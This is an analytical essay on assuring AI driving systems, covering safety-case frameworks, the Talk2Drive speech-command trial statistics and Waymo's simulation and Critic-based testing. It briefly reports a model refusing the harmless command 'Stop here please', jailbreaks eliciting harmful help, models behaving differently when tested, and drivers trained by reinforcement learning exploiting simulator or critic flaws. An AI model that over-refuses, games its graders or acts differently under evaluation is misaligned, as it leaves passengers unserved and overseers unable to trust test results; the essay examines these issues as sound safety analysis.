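*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two separate traditions. Safety engineers work on downstream safety, assessing a system in its context of use. Researchers who work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, focus on upstream safety. They typically study properties that matter in any context, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

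Habli and colleagues cite a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes before its release. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American institute found that certain prompts, known as jailbreaks, could get the model to help with harmful requests. A bus operator could learn from this that the safeguards are fallible, but would not learn whether the model can tell a cyclist from a parked bicycle in the rain.

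Upstream results still matter to the operator. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous general capabilities to a common-cause failure, because they can cause trouble in any system that uses the model. If evaluators find that a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, the operator has reason to doubt its own test results too. A bad upstream result can therefore be enough to reject a model for a safety-critical job, but even after good results the operator has to show that the model can do that job.

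Average accuracy is a poor substitute for such evidence. The National Academies compare an image classifier's 97% accuracy on a standard benchmark with the error rate of one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times too high, and a tenfold reduction would still leave it 3 million times too high.

This comparison is only rough. The benchmark measures errors per image, whereas safety targets generally limit dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian, so one error may do no harm. But errors may persist, since whatever makes the pedestrian hard to recognise in one image is probably still there in the next. The operator needs to know how often the whole system fails to stop in time, which neither figure provides.

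The best model on a benchmark may not be the best one for the job. Habli and colleagues report tests in which researchers gradually added haze to images and measured how well several classifiers performed. As the haze thickened, the best-performing model changed. An operator in a foggy port who chose the model that did best on clear images could end up with the wrong one.

Language models present a similar problem when the situation changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests 12 models on cases where new information makes a normally safe action harmful. For instance, pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually a safe response to a fault, but not when an ambulance is driving along it. The models stuck with the outdated action 17.4 percentage points more often in safety tasks than in everyday common-sense tasks, and high accuracy on the ordinary cases did not guarantee that a model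 would adapt. In many failures, the model correctly predicted the consequences but still chose the harmful action, so a test of its predictions alone would miss these failures.

Accuracy scores can also hide how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. Suppose two language models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 200, model A says 180 times that it does not know and gives 20 wrong answers, while model B gives 200 wrong answers. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but model A gives a wrong answer once in 50 questions and model B once in five. In a grid control room, an operator who is told "I don't know" can return to the usual procedure, but a confident wrong answer about how much load a line can carry could lead to an overload.

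Even those rates would apply only to the questions in the test. A model that usually recognises gaps in its general knowledge may still guess about a particular substation. The National Academies list detecting inputs outside a model's competence among the improvements machine learning needs before it is fit for safety-critical use. Their report, which covers knowledge up to the end of 2024, concluded that foundation models fell short of safety standards.

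### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose a way to fit the two kinds of evidence together. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument is a template for the safety case of a whole AI system. It has four connected parts:

- The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and how it affects people's freedom to decide for themselves.
- The system argument covers hazards, both inside and outside the operating domain, and the safeguards against them.
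- The purpose-specific model argument follows AMLAS from requirements through data to deployment.
- The general-purpose model argument covers the capabilities of a foundation model and the controls on them.

For a driverless shuttle that uses a vision-language model fine-tuned on local streets, the ethical argument would have to address pedestrians who share the risk but never ride in the shuttle. The system argument would cover what happens if snow starts to fall during a trip. In the purpose-specific argument, the operator would justify the fine-tuning images and the tests. The template allows this argument to rest on a general-purpose argument about the original model, where the supplier's evidence belongs.

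The template shows what evidence the operator lacks but cannot provide it. Habli and colleagues describe research on arguments for general-purpose models as early-stage and not yet independently scrutinised. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan build on the BIG argument for companies that integrate closed models into safety-critical systems. They also find that such models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a particular context.

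The general-purpose argument also lacks evidence the shuttle needs, which is evidence that the model performs reliably. The argument's main claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. A developer can support this by showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or that controls reduce the risk. This makes sense for bioweapons, where a less capable model is safer. But a shuttle usually becomes dangerous because the model fails at something it should do, such as noticing a child between parked cars, and evidence that the model cannot help a terrorist does not show that it will notice the child. The supplier would need to add evidence of reliability, and the operator would still have to check that evidence on its own streets.

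### The SimLingo safety case

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) attempts a more specific repair. It studies SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car using a camera and can follow instructions in ordinary language. These instructions create a hazard that earlier driving systems did not have, since a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

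Their method starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard automotive technique that rates each hazardous event by its severity, its likelihood and how well people could control it. They considered nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also added "safe events", in which the car should do as the passenger asks. They used this analysis to build two reusable argument patterns, one supporting the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other supporting the claim that it accepts safe ones.

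The argument needs to claim both that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it follows safe ones. A car that ignored every instruction would never obey a dangerous one, but it might also ignore a passenger who had seen a hazard and told it to stop. Yu and colleagues give a narrower reason for following safe instructions. The car must do so to reach its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. Penalty points are a reasonable measure of success in a driving competition, but a safety case for a real car would have to connect a wrongly rejected instruction to possible injuries.

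The procedure breaks each claim down by driving situation until the system's documents and outputs can provide evidence for it. Yu and colleagues do not set a maximum failure rate. By the zero-failure rule, to support a limit of about 1% in each of the nine situations, the system would have to correctly reject 300 dangerous instructions per situation, or 2,700 in total. The claim about safe instructions would need another 2,700. The instructions would have to vary rather than repeat a few phrases.

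Someone also has to label the instruction in each test as safe or dangerous given the surroundings, because "overtake" may be safe on an empty straight road but deadly before a bend. The nine situations describe ordinary driving, so the argument has no branch for a passenger who tells the car to cross a flooded road.

The main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The safety case offers no evidence that this claim would hold on a real street. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between different kinds of input, and uncertainty. The current patterns give engineers a useful list of what to prove about instructions, but only part of the argument that a car is safe.

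### Placing less trust in the model

Traditional assurance depends on understanding critical components almost completely. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of critical systems, consider this infeasible for machine learning. Their "dependability" perspective is therefore to trust the model as little as possible and base the safety claim on simpler components that guard against its errors. An operator who can do this no longer needs the supplier's training records for the most important part of the safety argument.

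How well a conventional program can check a model's output depends on the task. It can check whether a proposed power-station schedule would overload a line, because it can calculate the load from known equations. Checking whether a car's path is clear requires finding the people and vehicles on the road, which usually takes machine learning as well. The safety case must then include evidence about this second model, and about whether both models would miss the same pedestrian.

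In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale to that level of rigour. They recommend Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases. Barrett and colleagues describe it as examining the case for and against a claim, and the doubts that remain. For the shuttle, engineers would have to look for reasons good detection results might be misleading, such as test images the supplier had already used in training.

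### Language models as authors of safety cases

Safety cases for autonomous systems take a lot of work to create and are hard to maintain. Yu and colleagues support this point by citing Graydon and Lehman's 2025 NASA report on proposals to use language models to write or assess assurance arguments. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes how generative AI could help draft arguments and match evidence to claims faster, and mentions earlier work that prompted GPT-4 to write safety cases in a standard notation.

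A correctly formatted argument can still be wrong. A language model could cite a braking test on dry roads as evidence for a claim about wet ones, and the resulting diagram would look just like a sound one. Human review is a limited safeguard because people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. A second language model built on the same base model could miss the same error.

Barrett and colleagues are also concerned that a safety case written by a language model may look coherent even though nobody at the company understands the system. In the past, a good safety case was itself evidence that the people who wrote it had that understanding.

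Safety cases risked becoming a bureaucratic exercise long before language models existed. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which highlighted this risk. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Using language models to draft safety cases would make it easier to produce the documents without the thinking that is supposed to go into them.

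Barrett and colleagues suggest testing the decision-maker directly. Before approving a system, the decision-maker would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to state what they do not understand and whether it matters. Someone approving the shuttle might have to predict what it would do if its camera failed at a crossing, and then compare the prediction with a test result. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for their imaginary robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

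## A small study in detail: language models that turn speech into driving commands

Unlike SimLingo, Talk2Drive has run in a real car. Engineers at Purdue University in Indiana developed it to let people change how an automated car drives by talking to it, and first described it in 2023. The bench trial by Feakins and colleagues, published in June 2026, used its public version. The trial tested only 30 commands per model, so a reader can check most of the inferences by hand.

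### From speech to a moving car

*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Talk2Drive, a system that turns a passenger's speech into driving commands. If a passenger says, "Could you drive more conservatively?", Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser, turns the sound into text. Talk2Drive sends the text to a language model over the internet, along with the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather, the speed of the vehicle in front, instructions and worked examples. The model replies with a short program that sets, for example, a target speed of 40 km/h. Conventional driving software called Autoware then steers the car and controls its speed.

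The program had to pass two checks before it ran. One rejected code in an invalid format, and the other rejected unsafe settings, such as a target speed above the limit.

Feakins and colleagues tested PurdueDigitalTwin's public version, *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, in which the language model chooses a script, a short file of commands for the car's computer. Anyone who installs it has to edit the sample scripts to control a particular car. The bench trial therefore tested which script the model chose and how long it took, but not what a car would do next.

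### Thirty commands and a keyword rule

Feakins and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo (the default in the public code), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model on the same 30 commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. For each model, someone spoke the commands into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone, with the software's memory of earlier conversations turned off.

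The researchers scored the answers against Talk2Drive's keyword rule, which picks a script when it finds certain words in the command. They treated the rule as a fixed point of comparison, not as the right answer, and for good reason. For "Please speed up", the rule picked a left lane change. All four models did the same, so they got full marks for a manoeuvre the driver hadn't asked for. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rule picked a right lane change. GPT-5.2 chose to adjust the speed, which counted against it even though slowing down might have been safer.

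### Delays

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled at 30 km/h during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 38 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 38 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 44 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 876 m |

Except for Gemini's average, these figures cover the whole chain. Transcription alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, which was most of the delay with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even if the language model responded instantly, the car would still react more than a second after the driver spoke.

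Later commands could also take longer than the slowest of the 30. If the next command comes from the same mix under the same conditions, it has a 1 in 31 chance of doing so. A driver who gave ten commands a day could expect to see a longer delay within a few days.

### Refusals and misheard commands

In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. Feakins and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. This explanation is plausible, but one refusal is not enough to establish the cause.

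Other failures began with transcription. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The average ranged from 9% in the Gemini run to 17% in the GPT-5.2 run. Whisper did the transcription in every run, so this difference says nothing about the language models. The worst individual errors were much larger:

- In the GPT-5.2 run, "I want to leave easily after the event" became a ten-word sentence in Welsh. That makes nine errors for eight spoken words, a rate of 112.5%. GPT-5.2 still chose the exit script, as the rule did.
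- In the Gemini run, "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" became "you". Gemini chose to stop, which matched the rule, although it had received almost none of the command.
- In the Claude run, "Slow down and move to the right lane" produced an empty transcript. Claude chose a lane change to the left.
- In another Gemini transcript, "You drive too aggressively" lost its first word, which turned a complaint into something like an instruction.

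The lucky matches are as worrying as the errors. When a model receives almost none of a command, it should prompt the driver to repeat it, but the scoring gave credit for guessing the right script.

The two checks in the field version would have done little about these failures. The format check would have rejected GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal because it was not valid code, but the car still would not have stopped. The settings check would have blocked Claude's lane change only if the car was already in the leftmost lane or the move was unsafe in some other way the check covered.

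### How the results enter the safety argument

The argument starts from the claim that a feature controlled by a language model is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle and setting. Feakins and colleagues examine one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes. The model may respond too slowly, or it may not do what the driver intends, which they treat as a problem of value alignment. They then break these causes down into controls that a car maker would need to support with evidence.

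| Control | What the car maker has to show | What remains incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | The model suits the car and behaves acceptably in general | Methods for choosing such a model are largely untested |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning | Tests find the model's errors and further training corrects them | The trial found errors, and nobody has yet corrected and retested the models |
| Guardrails | A monitor catches unsafe outputs | It is unclear how such a monitor would work |
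| Response time | The whole chain responds in time and continues to do so | Most models were too slow for safe steering, and transcription was unreliable |

A small study is enough for this purpose, since a single relevant failure shows that a control needs more work.

The refusal fits the chosen hazard poorly, though, because a car that ignores a command to stop has a braking problem rather than a steering delay. A full safety case would need a separate branch for it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only a small part of the possible hazards, and they suggest reusing the argument's response-time branch to assess smaller or faster models.

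### What one refusal in 30 says about the rate

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3.3% of its commands, but a wide range of true refusal rates could have produced that result. An exact 95% interval gives the range. At its lower end, 30 commands would have only a 2.5% chance of producing any refusals at all:

1 − 0.975^(1/30) = 0.08%

The upper end of the range is the refusal rate p at which 30 commands would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one refusal or none. Solving (1 − p)^30 + 30p(1 − p)^29 = 0.025 gives p = 17.2%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one command in 1,200 to one in six.

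The usual shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives −3.1% to 9.8%. A refusal rate can't be negative, and the upper end is much too low. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that this shortcut usually understates the uncertainty in small tests of language models. They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better with small samples, because exact intervals tend to be slightly too wide. The Wilson interval here is 0.6% to 16.7%, so using it instead of the exact interval makes little practical difference.

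The number of commands may also be the wrong denominator. How often the car refuses to stop matters most to a passenger, and few of the 30 commands were requests to stop. If there were three such commands, one refusal would give an interval from 0.8% to 91% for the refusal rate. Repeating "Stop here please" several hundred times, in different voices and wordings, would be an easy way to learn more.

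### Why the models cannot be ranked

| Model | Agreement with the keyword rule | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 51% to 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 (63%) | 44% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 41% to 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 (57%) | 37% to 75% |

The intervals overlap heavily, but there could still be a real difference between the models. Because every model was given the same commands, a better test compares two models using only the commands where exactly one of them matched the rule. If both were equally likely to match it, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that did on any of these commands.

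Feakins and colleagues list two commands on which GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the rule and GPT-5.2 did not. GPT-5.2 matched the rule on four more commands overall, so it must have matched on at least six that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen by chance 29% of the time, and more disagreements in both directions would make the evidence weaker. The top and bottom models are therefore statistically indistinguishable, and so are those in between. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 200 separate commands per model.

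A larger test would also have to play the same recordings to every model. In this study, a person spoke the commands again each time, so the models received different transcripts. Even a reliable ranking would only show which model's output best matches a keyword rule.

The study shows that a refusal to stop, a lane change after an empty transcript and a delay of more than 100 seconds can all occur in this chain. How dangerous these failures would be depends on the car, since a refusal to stop could be harmless in a car with a separate braking system but deadly in one without. Newer models have since replaced all four in the study and might fail less often or in different ways. The 30 commands are still a useful starting point for testing them.

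### Are reasoning models too slow to drive?

Feakins and colleagues go further and call models that reason step by step before answering "entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts". Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Flash Preview responded with delays and that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was so slow that they abandoned testing it. These results are a good reason not to use either model, set up in this way, for urgent commands. But both models came from one company and ran on remote computers, so the delays also depended on the service.

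Such delays can change a great deal. For the first Talk2Drive trials, reported in *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) timed four models over a mobile connection. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the slowest, averaging 6 to 7 seconds depending on the group of drivers, while GPT-4 averaged 2.5 to 3 seconds. They attributed GPT-3.5 Turbo's slowness mainly to the number of people using it at the same time. In the 2026 trial, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest of the four models.

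*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a direct counterexample, a model that reasons in words as it plans a path. In road tests it had a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels less than a metre. Unlike Gemini, this model was built for driving.

In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what causes delay in Alpamayo 1, a model NVIDIA has released openly. The delay grew with the length of the reasoning and the number of possible paths the model generated. They cut the delay by up to 69% by letting all the paths share one piece of reasoning and removing wasted computing steps. On their computer, preparing the inputs alone took about 0.25 seconds, longer than the entire delay in the road tests. A model's speed therefore has to be measured on the hardware and settings that the car will use.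 A fast answer can still be wrong, so Alpamayo's speed is not evidence that its driving is safe.

### The original field trials

The bench trial had no passengers. In earlier road experiments, Cui and colleagues used a 2019 Lexus with a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The first trials centred on a loop of about 300 metres in a stadium car park with a speed limit of 15 km/h. Later ones covered a highway and an intersection at a proving ground in Columbus, Indiana. According to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*, the site used to be an airport runway, and Toyota supported the work with gift funding.

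*LLM4AD* (2024), a longer account by the Talk2Drive developers, reports seven drivers with an average age of 27. They rode with either Talk2Drive or a keyword-based system, without knowing which, and took over when they were dissatisfied. The table gives the share of trips with a takeover, first for the keyword system and then for Talk2Drive.

| Setting | Direct command ("Drive as fast as you can") | Strong hint ("You are driving too conservatively") | Mild hint ("I feel a bit motion-sick right now") |
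|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 33% → 7% | 63% → 20% | 77% → 31% |
| Intersection | 33% → 11% | 71% → 29% | 48% → 21% |
| Parking | 7% → 0% | 20% → 0% | 67% → 24% |

The improvement is consistent, and hiding which system was in use makes it more credible. But Cui and colleagues give percentages without the number of trips, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals or the total distance. If one of the zero takeover rates came from 15 trips, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Takeovers also measure whether people liked the driving rather than whether it was safe. Drivers rejected the keyword system in up to 77% of trips, which is another reason not to treat agreement with a keyword rule as a sign of quality in the 2026 trial.

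The trials included a safety measure, time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds and directions. Cui and colleagues set 1.5 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to react. When the car did not yield at the intersection, the time to collision was 0.94 seconds with Talk2Drive and 1.14 seconds with human drivers. The researchers describe these cases as above the threshold, but both figures are below it. Talk2Drive received the higher overall driving score because both got zero for time to collision and Talk2Drive did better on other measures, such as smoothness. Purdue University announced that the car beat every baseline value, but this is wrong for time to collision, the measure most closely tied to crashes.

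The first trials also contain an early example of a misunderstood command. Cui and colleagues report that 100% of the generated code ran successfully, but after one group's mild hints, GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the car's average speed by 38.5%, while the other three models raised it by about 36%.

The developers agree with Feakins and colleagues about urgent manoeuvres. In *LLM4AD* they call a remote language model unsuitable for emergency braking and argue that language models should not directly control safety-critical functions. In their design, Autoware steers the car, so a slow reply from the model delays changes in driving style but not steering. The hazard in the 2026 safety argument would apply if a car maker gave the model more control.

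The Purdue group later put a smaller model inside the car, which removes the dependence on a remote service. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), participants made one trip with the new system and one with a conventional controller for each instruction. Takeovers fell from 19.44% to 5.56% of trips after direct instructions and from 36.11% to 8.33% after indirect ones. These percentages are consistent with 36 trips per system for each type of instruction, with takeovers falling from 7 to 2 and from 13 to 3. If so, chance could explain the result for direct instructions, since a difference that large would arise by chance at least about 6% of the time, however the takeovers were distributed across the paired trips. For indirect instructions, that probability is at most 2%, provided that repeated trips by the same person count as independent.

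## Testing a driving model before release

The Talk2Drive trials involved a few people and a few roads. Robotaxi companies test on a far larger scale, mostly in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes an automated system that grades millions of road miles each week and tens of billions in simulation. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, 10 billion would be enough, by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, to measure a fatality rate as low as the human one to within 20%. The value of a simulated mile as evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches the road and how reliably the grading system detects bad driving.

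### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a foundation model with three main parts. One part, a sensor fusion encoder, combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It produces a description of the objects around the car, along with embeddings, lists of numbers that carry further detail. The encoder is fast enough for split-second reactions.

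A slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may detect enough room to pass, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

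Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so in its design they only give hints. A late hint might delay a detour but not ordinary braking. If the vision-language model were the only part of the system able to recognise a hazard, the car would still have to wait for its hint.

### Why a test of the teacher is not a test of the student

The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it to three jobs (driving, simulating and judging driving), which produces three large "teacher" models. It then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, a process called distillation. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) explains that a student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible answers. If the teacher gives a cyclist a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of turning,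 the student learns to treat the turn as a real possibility.

Using the teacher's test results as evidence about the student assumes that those results transfer. They may not, because the student is smaller and learns to imitate the teacher on a limited set of examples. If one test scene in 1,000 shows a child running into the road, the student could disagree with the teacher in every one of those scenes and still agree with it in 99.9% of the test.

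Teacher and student may also receive different information. In *OPTED* (2026), a method for training driving models, the teacher receives the simulator's record of the scene, while the student receives only camera images. The teacher might slow down for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but the pedestrian would not appear in the student's images. Waymo gives the student in the car the same structure as the foundation model, which should help it imitate the teacher. Even so, engineers have to test the student itself on the car's hardware. They also have to check the student versions of the simulator and the grading system, because the large-scale testing relies on them.

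### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Engineers can test a driving system in chosen scenarios instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of foundation models to create such scenarios, because older methods often produce unrealistic ones with too little variety.

In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recorded drive and examine the path the system proposes. The proposal doesn't affect the recording, so if the system proposes braking, the car behind still moves as it did in the original drive. Small errors do not build up, because each new frame shows the road from the recorded position. A system that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second would be only 10 centimetres off in each one-second test, but a metre off after ten seconds of real driving. In closed-loop simulation, the car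 goes where the system steers it and the surroundings react.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven systems, the distance between the proposed path and the human driver's path did not reliably predict the closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which combines measures such as collisions and progress along the route, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means an identical order).

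The correlation for the collision measure alone was only 0.45. With eight systems, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9, so we can conclude little from it. The closed-loop score is also an imperfect measure of safety, since it deducts points for driving too slowly. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in the closed-loop test. That test ran in the CARLA simulator, so even a perfect correlation would not show that either score predicts driving on a real road.

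Some simulators are only partly closed-loop. In Nvidia's AlpaSim, the tested system controls its own car, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements, according to *Argus* (2026). The 2026 AlpaSim challenge also limits the car to within 4 metres of the recorded path, because the reconstructed scenes are accurate only near it. The scenes last about 20 seconds at most.

### The Waymo World Model and the critic

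A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for scenes the company's cars never recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first.

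Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that three months later, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded roads. The ability to simulate a hazard therefore does not guarantee that the cars can handle it.

Waymo's grading system, the Critic, looks for faults ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo trains its driving software, the Driver, in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The Critic also flags poor driving in the logs of real trips. Waymo then generates better responses to those events, trains the Driver on them, tests the new version in the simulator and uses the Critic to verify the fix.

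### When the tests share the Driver's blind spots

For a safety case, the main weakness of this evidence is that one foundation model underlies the Driver, the simulator and the Critic, which Waymo presents as an advantage. If the foundation model represents deep flood water as a wet road, the Driver might drive straight through it, the simulator might show the car passing unharmed, and the Critic might rate the drive highly because it was smooth.

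The size of the problem depends on how often both checks miss the same hazard. If checks A and B each miss 1% of hazards, the share that both miss is 1% multiplied by the chance that B misses a hazard that A has missed.

| Chance that B misses a hazard that A has missed | Share of hazards that both miss | Out of 1 million hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
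| 50% | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| 100% (errors always coincide) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Each check still misses 1% of hazards in every row, so testing the checks separately cannot reveal how often both miss the same hazard. Testers would need to collect a set of events that the Driver is known to have handled badly and count how many the Critic fails to flag. If it flagged all 300 events in a representative set, the rule of 3/n would put its miss rate on such events below about 1%. The events would have to come from sources other than the Critic, such as crash reports, passenger complaints or people reviewing randomly chosen trips, because a set compiled by the Critic would contain only the failures it can find.

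Reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect shared errors. A Driver trained for high scores in the simulator may learn behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator or Critic. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a controller that exploits such a flaw or reaches unfamiliar situations. One safeguard would be to keep a separate simulator and critic that the Driver never trains against. Waymo does not say whether it does this.

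The Waymo World Model may reduce the overlap because it is built on Genie 3, which was trained on general videos rather than only on Waymo's drives. But Waymo then adapted Genie 3 to its own sensors, and Google developed both Genie 3 and Gemini, so some errors could still overlap.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". It partly addresses this by having the foundation model produce explicit intermediate results, such as road layouts and lists of objects. Ordinary software can then check whether a planned path runs through a listed pedestrian. This can catch a planning error, but it can't catch a pedestrian the encoder missed, because that pedestrian won't be on the list. Outsiders would need the lists and the raw sensor recordings from the same trips to measure how often the encoder misses pedestrians.

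Waymo also says it combines the Critic with "calibrated driving data" to measure driving quality precisely in any scenario. It does not explain the calibration or give the Critic's error rates. Waymo could make this claim testable by publishing a forecast of, for example, sudden stops per 1,000 miles before it enters a new city, and the actual number afterward. Crash records let outsiders judge the finished system, but they do not show how accurate the simulations were.

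Human governance is the third safeguard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that each new software version needs a readiness determination before use, as does any major hardware change or significant expansion of the operating domain. Waymo bases the determination on the results of several methods and on expert judgment. People may notice a hazard that all three models miss, but they have to know where to look among billions of simulated miles. Outsiders can read the procedure, but they would need records of individual decisions to know how often it has stopped a release.

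Two other tools could provide separate checks. An onboard validation layer checks each path before the car follows it. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* that Waymo has also built ReD, a virtual human driver. Comparing the Driver with ReD could expose errors that the Critic misses, as long as ReD does not make the same errors.

Waymo says there is no substitute for driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulations and human-supervised drives may not show.

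### How closely simulation matches the road

A realistic video can still be a poor test. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for a world model used to test driving:

- At level 0, its videos look realistic.
- At level 1, different actions by the car produce different results.
- At level 2, its developers have declared the conditions and length of time for which its reactions are valid, and it refuses to give results outside them.
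- At level 3, testers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the driving system.
- At level 4, measurements show that good results in the simulator predict good results on the road.

A pass in the simulator counts as safety evidence only at level 4. Oefinger and colleagues tested two research models, Vista and Epona, at the lower levels, using 400 clips. Vista's videos scored slightly better for visual realism, but Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% expected from guessing. On average, Vista stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels about 27 metres in 3.2 seconds. Two models are too few to show how common this reversal is, but the results show that better-looking video does not guarantee a better test. Waymo published many videos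 with its World Model but no measurement of the model's realism.

The most direct check on a simulated test is to compare the same drive in reality and in simulation. Researchers rarely do this for end-to-end driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that real traffic never repeats exactly, and that controlling it could endanger other road users.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, avoids the problem by driving first and then rebuilding the recorded scene in its simulator. The same software drives the simulated version, and engineers measure the distance between the real and simulated paths. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reports a score of 99.7%, which means an average relative difference of 0.3%. Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving.

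The score is useful, but Urtasun does not say how many drives it covers or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a 0.3% difference over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, about 40% of the width of a typical US lane. An average can also hide a serious mismatch. If 999 drives scored 99.8% and one scored zero, the average would still be 99.7%. The five published examples are routine highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and merging, so they provide little evidence that the simulator can reproduce an emergency.

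Nvidia compared two simulators in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). Four driving models attempted 501 scenes in OmniDreams, which generates its images, and in NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes. Ranked by their rate of collisions and off-road incidents, the models came in the same order in both simulators. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two orders would match by chance about 4% of the time. But three of the four were the same model with four, two or one camera, and more cameras predictably led to fewer incidents.

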